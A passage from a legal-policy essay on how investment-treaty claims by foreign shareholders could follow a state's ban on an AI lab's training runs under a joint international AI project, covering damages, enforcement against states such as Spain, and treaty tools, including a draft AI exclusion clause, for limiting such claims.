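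The $1.4bn figure is based on the 60% share from *CC/Devas* and the assumption that each part of the ban caused a proportional part of the loss. The law firm Freshfields notes that tribunals face complex questions of causation when only some of a state's measures are unlawful, and cites *Eco Oro* as an example.

The $2.1bn figure assumes that H might have lawfully banned L's training even without the breach. S would have a good reply if the price investors paid for L already reflected the risk of a ban. Suppose they thought there was a 40% chance of a ban that would leave L worth $30bn. They would then have paid $100bn for L only if they expected it to be worth about $147bn without a ban. Deducting another 40% from that price would count the risk twice.

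H might want to apply both reductions, which would leave $0.84bn. A tribunal should be careful about allowing this, because it may give H credit twice for the same lawful ban.

#### The valuation date and interest

The $5bn figure depends on valuing the shares just before the ban. If H announced its plans in January and passed the law in June, L's share price would probably fall in between, and a June valuation would make the loss look smaller. Many treaties deal with this by setting the valuation date just before the expropriation took place or became public, whichever was earlier. The *Tethyan* tribunal used the date the authorities refused the lease.

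Some tribunals have allowed a later valuation date when the expropriation was unlawful. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), the claimants' airport business in Budapest had become more valuable since Hungary took it over, and the tribunal valued it as of the date of the award. S would want the same if other labs' shares had tripled during the arbitration. H would answer that nobody knows whether L would have gained as much value.

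Interest can add a lot to an award. Bear Creek received 5% a year, compounded quarterly. At that rate, $3.5bn would grow to about $4.3bn in four years.

#### Compensation for both the lab and its shareholder

If L won compensation in H's courts first, a tribunal could deduct S's share of it from the award. If the tribunal ruled first, H could pay S $3.5bn and then have to pay L $70bn for the same ban. The payment to L would restore L's value to $100bn and the value of S's shares to $5bn, and S would also keep the $3.5bn.

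The American agreements require an investor to give up other legal proceedings over the same measure, but a waiver by S would not bind L. A tribunal could make S promise to repay any duplicate compensation, or H could ask its own courts to reduce L's damages.

Tribunals do not always prevent such overlaps. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, and a Dutch company he controlled brought separate claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station. In September 2001 Lauder's tribunal awarded him nothing. Ten days later the company won its case, and it eventually received about $270m plus interest. The Czech Republic avoided paying twice only because Lauder's own claim failed.

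### From award to payment

If H refused to pay, S could go to the courts of any country where H has assets. S would first ask a court to recognise the award and turn it into something like a domestic judgment. It would then have to find property that the court could seize.

Recognition is easier with an ICSID award, because a court in another member state may not re-examine it. If S sought enforcement under the New York Convention instead, H could object that it never validly agreed to arbitrate, that it had no proper chance to present its case, or that the tribunal exceeded its powers. H could also argue that enforcement would violate the public policy of the country where S was trying to collect, or that a court at the seat of the arbitration had set the award aside.

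States have also tried to stop recognition by claiming sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not normally judge another state. On 4 March 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in two ICSID cases. Spain owed two renewable-energy investors €101m, and Zimbabwe owed $124m plus interest for land it had expropriated. In *The Kingdom of Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg S.À.R.L* (2026), the court held unanimously that both states had accepted the jurisdiction of the English courts when they joined the ICSID Convention. Article 54 of the convention never mentions a waiver of immunity, but the court thought the article's promise of enforcement would be worthless if states could plead immunity.

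The court did not decide whether British law's separate exception for states that have agreed to arbitrate also applied. S might need that exception if it held an award under the UNCITRAL rules. The Court of Appeal had suggested that an English judge would then have to check independently whether H had agreed to arbitrate the dispute.

Article 55 of the ICSID Convention preserves the immunity of a state's property from seizure, even after an ICSID award. In the United States, creditors can seize only property that a foreign state uses for commercial activity, according to Mondaq's *Enforcing Arbitral Awards Against Sovereigns*. Military property is immune. Property that a central bank holds for its own account is also immune, unless the state has explicitly waived that protection. But American courts let creditors demand information about a state's assets anywhere in the world.

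If a joint AI project sold access to its models abroad, S might try to seize H's share of the revenue. H would reply that the project is a separate body or that its data centres serve a military purpose. American courts presume that a state-owned company is legally separate from the state, but a creditor can overcome this presumption by showing that the state controls the company very closely. S would find that hard to show if H were only one of nine members.

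S could also ask T for help. The ICSID Convention normally bars a home state from bringing an international claim over a dispute that its investor has taken to arbitration, but the bar ends if the host state fails to comply with the award. T could then bring a claim against H, if it was willing to risk a diplomatic dispute over money owed to a private investor.

### Spain's unpaid awards

Governments often pay. Canada and Mexico, for example, have generally paid the investors who won against them under NAFTA. But Spain, a wealthy democracy, has long refused to pay investors who won against it.

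Spain had 27 unpaid renewable-energy awards against it in October 2026, worth about €1.75bn, plus more than €595m in accumulated financial and legal costs, according to OKDIARIO's *España condenada en Singapur a pagar 291 millones por los impagos*. The newspaper is hostile to the Spanish government and takes some of its figures from the creditors. In May, El Periódico's *Un fondo buitre embarga 840 millones a España y presiona al Gobierno* (2026) gave a similar total of over €2.3bn.

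Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal over three awards worth about €360m. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) reports that four more American rulings by early October brought the enforceable total to about €935m. On 19 October Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the recognition of the largest of the three awards, €291m to the energy company NextEra. NextEra is still trying to collect, more than twelve years after it began arbitration in May 2014. It won in 2019, and Spain failed to have the award annulled in 2022, according to Libertad Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla del caso NextEra por los impagos* (2026).

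The dispute continues in both Europe and the United States. In November the German company E.ON asked a Washington court to enforce an award of €314.4m against Spain (Rothauser 2026, *E.ON Seeks To Enforce €314M Award Against Spain*). The same month, other investors were defending their awards there against further Spanish appeals (Hanson 2026, *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain*).

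Spain has a legal reason for refusing to pay that many host states would lack. The European Commission regards the awards to EU investors as illegal state aid, and in March 2025 it ordered Spain not to pay one of them and to resist its recognition worldwide. But Cándido reports in *US authorises new seizures against Spain worth another 41 million euros* that an American judge was unimpressed by this defence in a case brought by the British firm InfraRed, because Spain had never formally asked the Commission for permission to find a solution. By then, interest and legal costs had increased the debt from €28m to about €41m.

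Belgium has been the creditors' most promising place to collect. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation based in Brussels, makes regular payments to Enaire, Spain's state-owned air navigation company. By May 2026 Belgian courts had let creditors block about €840m of that money. H's income from a joint AI project might be open to seizure in the same way if the project had its headquarters in a country whose courts allowed it.

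On 20 October, however, a Brussels court annulled one of these seizures and ordered the release of €75.8m to Spain. Europa Press's *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* reports that the court considered enforcing the award contrary to EU law, even though the ICSID Convention made it enforceable. The creditor can appeal. If H and T were both in the EU, S would face the same objection, but a shareholder from outside the EU could avoid much of it.

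Spain is known to have paid only one of these awards, which was won by a Japanese investor, JGC. JGC had sold its rights to Blasket, an American fund that buys unpaid awards, and in 2025 Spain paid Blasket €32m with the Commission's permission. S could also sell its award, probably at a large discount, if it did not want to spend a decade in court.

Pakistan's dispute with Tethyan ended in a different kind of deal. In 2022 Barrick agreed to return and develop Reko Diq, with Barrick and Pakistani public bodies each holding half of the project. Antofagasta left in return for $900m, and the owners gave up the award. H might similarly offer S a stake in the joint project that excluded L, instead of cash, since Forethought's design would let outside companies hold non-voting equity.

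## How states could limit claims before starting a joint project

A state that plans to join an AI project could try to limit treaty claims in advance. Joining would not limit them by itself, because a state's promises to one group of countries do not release it from its promises to others.

### When two treaties conflict

The project's founding treaty might require H to stop L's training runs, while H's investment treaty with T requires H to treat S fairly. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* governs such conflicts. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

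If T also joins the project, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible. But this rule applies only to treaties on the same subject, and S would argue that AI and investment are different subjects. S could add that the treaties are compatible, since H can stop the training and still pay compensation. The members should therefore state in the founding treaty exactly which investment claims it ends.

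If T stays out, H still owes T everything it promised. A treaty cannot create obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, and H cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a state with two incompatible treaties risks being held responsible for breaching one of them. It advised states to settle such conflicts in advance with a clear and specific clause, but warned that the clause cannot affect the rights of third parties.

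H would probably also fail if it argued that AI had changed the world since it signed the treaty with T. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty over an unforeseen change of circumstances only if the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. H would still have to do what it originally promised, but doing so would be much more expensive.

An investor's right to bring a claim therefore depends heavily on whether its home state is a member. In Forethought's design, the United States and South Korea are both founders, so they could agree to end SK Telecom's right to bring a claim over its Anthropic shares. Singapore and Oman are not founders, so GIC, Temasek and the Oman Investment Authority would keep their rights.

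Agreements with many parties need more care, including the CPTPP, to which five of the proposed founders belong (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan). Under the Vienna Convention, some parties to a treaty may change it among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not undermine the treaty's purpose. They must also notify the others. Japan and Canada could probably use this rule to stop Fujitsu from bringing a claim over its shares in Cohere, but a Singaporean shareholder could still sue Canada.

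### A binding Security Council resolution

A binding decision of the UN Security Council could override H's treaty with an outside state such as T. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement. The International Law Commission's study group concluded that this extends to the Council's binding decisions, and that a conflicting rule becomes inapplicable to the extent of the conflict. If the Council ordered every state to stop training runs above a certain size, T could not rely on a treaty that required H to allow them.

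Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution. Only two, the United States and Britain, are founders in Forethought's design. China and Russia would have little reason to endorse a project that left them out, though they might be more willing to support a limit that applied to everyone. The agreement Finke considers, between the NATO states and China, would leave Russia as the only permanent member outside it.

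Even with a resolution, S could argue there was no conflict, because the Council had ordered H to stop the training but had not forbidden it to pay. The Council could meet this argument by expressly barring claims. It did something similar in 1991, when Resolution 687 required states to ensure that Iraq and people in Iraq could not claim over contracts that UN sanctions had disrupted. But that measure was aimed at the target of the sanctions, whereas S has done nothing wrong. A limit on everyone's training would also not explain why H chose R over L.

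### Keeping a subject out of arbitration

H could instead ask its treaty partners to exclude AI measures from investor arbitration. The best-known model is the tobacco clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the trade agreement that became the CPTPP after the United States withdrew. *The Trans-Pacific Partnership Tobacco Carve-Out Precedent* explains that several negotiating states wanted the clause because tobacco companies had used BITs to challenge plain packaging.

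The clause is Article 29.5 of *Chapter 29 Exceptions and General Provisions*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). Under it, a state "may elect to deny the benefits" of investor arbitration for "claims challenging a tobacco control measure". The state can do so before an investor files or while the case is under way, and the claim then ends. A footnote defines these measures broadly, to include rules on producing, packaging, marketing, selling and using manufactured tobacco products, as well as inspections and other enforcement. It excludes rules on tobacco leaf that has not reached a manufacturer.

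The clause removes only the procedure that investors use to bring claims under the treaty. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, points out that the duties of national treatment, fair treatment and compensation for expropriation still apply to tobacco, and that states can still bring cases against each other over them. If H and T had a similar clause on AI, S would have to persuade T's government to bring a case on its behalf.

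A company may also be able to use a different treaty. Philip Morris sued Australia under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong, which Australia replaced in 2020 with one that keeps tobacco measures out of investor arbitration. H would have to negotiate such changes with many countries, because investors could otherwise hold their shares through a country that had not agreed.

The TPP treats taxes more cautiously. An investor that wants to challenge a tax as an expropriation must first refer the question to the tax authorities of both states. If they agree within six months that the tax is not an expropriation, the investor cannot bring that claim. Otherwise the arbitration can go ahead. H and T could give their AI safety authorities the same role. T might accept this more readily than a complete exclusion, but T could let S's claim proceed by declining to agree with H.

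### Agreeing on what a treaty means

H and T might prefer to keep the treaty's text and agree on how to read it. The three NAFTA governments did this through their Free Trade Commission, whose *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) narrowed fair and equitable treatment. This was much quicker than amending NAFTA, because the agreement already made the commission's interpretations binding on tribunals. The notes also affected pending cases.

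One of those cases was *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, in which the tribunal had already found Canada liable. The tribunal thought the governments had amended the treaty rather than interpreted it, but it did not have to decide the point because it considered that Canada had also breached the narrower standard.

Governments can clarify a vague phrase in this way, but they could hardly interpret a treaty that protects all shares as excluding shares in AI labs. H and T could more plausibly agree that a training limit under an international safety agreement is not normally an indirect expropriation, or that investors cannot reasonably expect large training runs to remain unregulated.

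Most BITs have no commission with this power. The Vienna Convention requires a tribunal to take account of a later agreement between the treaty parties about what the treaty means, but does not make that agreement decisive. The agreement's form may also matter, since the majority in *Eco Oro* rejected a reading that Canada and Colombia had both put forward during the case. H and T would do better to sign a formal agreement before a dispute arises, since S would call a later one an attempt to change the rules after the dispute began.

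### General exceptions

A general exception lets a state take measures for listed purposes, such as protecting human life or health. According to McLaughlin, the vast majority of investment treaties have no exceptions. Even the TPP's general exceptions do not apply to its investment chapter. When a general exception applies, the state often has to show that its measure was necessary and not a disguised restriction on investors. H's decision to admit R would make both harder to show. McLaughlin also doubts that arbitrators are qualified to judge whether a less restrictive AI rule would have worked.

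States can add new purposes to these lists. Singapore, Japan, Canada and the EU have included privacy in some of their treaties, and the project's members could add catastrophic AI risk. After *Eco Oro*, they should also state that a measure within the exception requires no compensation. Without those words, H might show that the exception applies and still have to pay.

### Ending a treaty by consent

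H and T can agree to end their treaty at any time, but the sunset clause keeps protecting existing investments, often for ten to twenty years. Because the two states wrote that clause, they can try to delete it too. Most EU members did so in 2020, when they ended their BITs with one another and declared that the sunset clauses no longer had any effect.

A tribunal may or may not accept this for an existing investment. Under the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not affect rights the parties acquired under it, unless they agree otherwise. H would argue that the parties are the two states, which can give up their rights. S would answer that the treaty gave rights to investors directly, and that H and T could not take them back after S had paid $2bn.

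S would be in a stronger position if it had already filed its claim. Once an investor and a state have both consented to ICSID arbitration, neither can withdraw its consent unilaterally. An agreement between H and T is therefore most likely to work if they make it before the ban.

### Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty

If T refused to cooperate, H could still withdraw from the treaty on its own, but withdrawal can take years to end the risk of claims. Investors had brought 162 known cases under the Energy Charter Treaty by December 2023, Mondaq reports, and critics argued that the treaty made it harder for governments to act on climate change. Germany, which Vattenfall had sued under the treaty, left in December 2023, and the EU's withdrawal took effect on 28 June 2025. The treaty's sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal, so Germany could face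 claims until December 2043.

Italy left the treaty in January 2016 and in the same month refused the British company Rockhopper permission to produce oil off its coast. The sunset clause still allowed Rockhopper to bring a claim the following year, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190m. A committee later annulled the award for reasons unrelated to the clause.

#### The attempt to cancel the sunset clause

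In June 2024 the EU and most of its members tried to remove this risk among themselves by declaring that the treaty's arbitration clause "cannot and never could" serve as a basis for claims by EU investors against EU states. On this view, those investors never had a right to arbitration that the sunset clause could prolong. The EU and these members also prepared an agreement to the same effect. About 70% of the known cases were brought by EU investors against EU states, so a great deal of money depended on the argument. Mondaq describes the declaration as purely political and its legal effect as uncertain.

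Tribunals had mostly rejected the EU's position before the declaration. Gantz (2024), in *Does the EU's Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise*, identifies *Green Power v. Spain* as the exception. That tribunal, which had its legal seat in the EU, declined to hear the case because it considered EU law superior to the treaty. Most other tribunals have held that their authority comes from the treaty, which contained no exception for disputes within the EU.

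Members of a joint project could make a more convincing case than EU states did if they acted early. EU states had offered arbitration to one another's investors for years before declaring that the offer had never been valid. H and T would only be withdrawing AI measures from their offer, and they would do so before any investor had accepted it.

#### Phasing out protection

The Energy Charter Treaty's members have also adopted a more gradual method. Under amendments from December 2024, many new fossil-fuel investments in the EU lose protection from September 2025. Existing ones keep it for up to ten years after the relevant section enters into force, but not beyond the end of 2040. Many states refused to apply the amendments provisionally, and the treaty's 20-year sunset clause was left unchanged.

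Even ten years is a long time in AI. Finke recommends letting a state leave an agreement limiting AI at four months' notice. H might join such an agreement, leave it and lift its ban while still facing claims under an investment treaty it had withdrawn from years earlier.

Leaving a treaty early would still limit a host state's exposure to claims by new investors, which matters because AI labs raise money so quickly. If the withdrawal took effect between two of a lab's funding rounds, the treaty would normally protect only the shares that investors bought in the first round.

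### Whether treaty wording affects the number of claims

States add restrictive clauses partly to discourage claims, but there is little evidence that most of these clauses do so. In *From Human Mapping to Machine Embedding* (2025), Park compared 2,148 treaties with 1,060 investor claims filed before 2020. Park used a language model to measure how closely each treaty resembled the 2012 American model treaty, then used a statistical model to estimate which features were associated with more claims per year, controlling for financial crises and earlier cases.

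A treaty's rules for starting a case were the strongest predictor of how many claims investors filed. They filed more under treaties whose rules resembled the American model. Clauses that excluded a policy area, self-judging security exceptions and treaty termination had no significant effect. Sunset clauses, which let investors bring claims for a period after a treaty ends, could explain the result for termination, but Park did not test this.

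Some restrictions were associated with fewer claims. In Park's main model, treaties with a time limit for filing had about a third as many claims as otherwise similar treaties. Those that made investors choose between domestic courts and arbitration had about 60% fewer, and those that exempted general regulation from expropriation had about 85% fewer. But treaties that mentioned the right to regulate had more than three times as many claims, which suggests that these differences are not due only to the clauses themselves. As Park acknowledges, states that expect to be sued may be more likely to adopt protective clauses.

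Park's results are a weak argument against an AI exclusion. Such a clause could stop every claim over AI yet barely change the total number of claims under a treaty, because investors sue over so many other things. The study also counts claims filed rather than their outcomes. Angel Seda sued Colombia over his hotel project despite Colombia's self-judging security exception, but Colombia won the case by relying on that exception.

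### An exclusion clause for AI

The tobacco clause would need several additions to work for a joint AI project. In plain words, a clause between H and T might provide:

> An investor may not bring a claim under this treaty over a measure that limits, licenses or reserves the training of AI models above a size that the joint project has published, or that restricts chips, computing power or services for such training. This covers existing investments and shares that an investor holds through other companies. An investor cannot use a sunset clause or a most-favoured-nation clause to avoid it, and neither state may bring the claim on an investor's behalf. An investor may still bring a claim if the state takes chips, model weights or other property, or if it admits one lab and excludes another without applying published criteria. A claim about the criteria is barred if the AI safety authorities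 of both states agree within six months that the state did apply them. This clause ends when the limit on training ends.

The reference to chips and services is necessary because H might exclude L by regulating L's suppliers, much as Sweden excluded Huawei by regulating mobile operators. The ban on claims by T closes the gap that PHCC found in the tobacco clause.

If H and T had agreed to this before the ban, S could not recover the loss caused by the training limit itself. S could still argue that H ignored its own criteria when it admitted R. Suppose L would have had a 30% chance of being chosen in a fair selection, and a place in the project would have kept L's value at $100bn. S's claim would then be worth about $1bn instead of $3.5bn.

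The other tools would leave S in quite different positions:

| What H does before the ban | Does T have to agree? | What S can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the project without T | No | Bring the same claim as before |
| Relies on a binding Security Council resolution | No, unless T has a veto | Challenge the choice of R, and perhaps claim compensation for the ban |
| Agrees with T on an interpretation | Yes | Bring a claim, with less chance of winning on the points the states clarified |
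| Ends the treaty and its sunset clause with T | Yes | Argue that the states could not remove its existing rights |
| Withdraws from the treaty alone | No | Bring a claim until the sunset period ends |

The tools most likely to protect H all need T's consent. If T had stayed out of the project, it would have little reason to give up its investors' rights, so H might have to offer something in return, such as access to the project's models.

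### The case against an exclusion

Investors might put less money into H if it could remove their protection whenever an industry became important. According to Gantz, American business groups still strongly defend investor arbitration, although politicians in both main parties have turned against it. But he notes that American companies have invested heavily in China, Brazil and India without investment treaties. The AI industry is an even better example, because SoftBank, MGX and QIA bought shares in American labs without a right to arbitration. An exclusion would probably do little harm to investment in AI, though investors in biotechnology or chips might wonder whether their industry would be next.

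A more serious risk is that a government could describe ordinary industrial policy as AI safety and use the exclusion to protect a national champion. McLaughlin argues that treaties should do more to prevent protectionism as AI spreads, and an unconditional exclusion would make protectionism easier. The draft clause limits this risk by covering only training above a published size and by allowing claims over unfair selection. H's negotiators might be tempted to drop these conditions because they leave H open to some claims.

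An exclusion that covers existing investments also harms investors who relied on the treaty. S may have been willing to pay $2bn partly because the treaty promised it arbitration if H treated it badly. Withdrawing that promise after S has acted on it would be unfair, even though L's domestic shareholders never had the same protection.

The states could compromise by guaranteeing that investors recover the money they put in. S would then receive only $0.5bn, but someone who bought an identical stake for $5bn the day before the ban would receive $3.5bn. The guarantee would need an early cut-off date, or it would reward people who bought shares when a ban was already likely.

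### Precautions that require no treaty change

Governments may not change their treaties in time, even when they know about a problem. The EU's highest court found in 2009 that investment treaties of Austria, Sweden and Finland conflicted with the EU's power to impose sanctions, because the treaties promised investors they could move their capital freely. PowerShift's *Russian oligarchs sue over sanctions* reports that these states and others with similar clauses did not renegotiate or cancel their treaties in the following years. PowerShift campaigns against such treaties, but its account is plausible, since renegotiation takes time and investors may never bring a claim.

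H can reduce its risk without waiting for T. Before it announces anything, it should find out which foreign shareholders the excluded labs have, including those that invest through funds and subsidiaries, and which treaties protect them. Once H has decided on a ban, it should announce the ban promptly and clearly, because months of rumours would give investors time to move their shares to another country. Investors who move their shares after the announcement would face the objection that defeated Philip Morris's claim against Australia. H could also send early notices under any denial-of-benefits clauses, so that a shell company could not complain that the notice came too late.

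H can also limit claims through its agreements with labs. If it gives L a grant or cheap land for a data centre, it can state in the contract that it is making no promise about future training rules. It can also require L to give up treaty claims over those rules, and ask large foreign shareholders to sign as well, as Vattenfall's Swedish parent did in Germany. Small shareholders would be harder to include, especially after L had listed on a stock exchange.

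Finally, the project's members could agree to share the cost of any award against H. If they did so in proportion to their votes in Forethought's design, the United States would pay 52% of a $3.5bn award, or $1.82bn. S would still receive the full $3.5bn, but every member would have a financial reason to insist on a fair selection.
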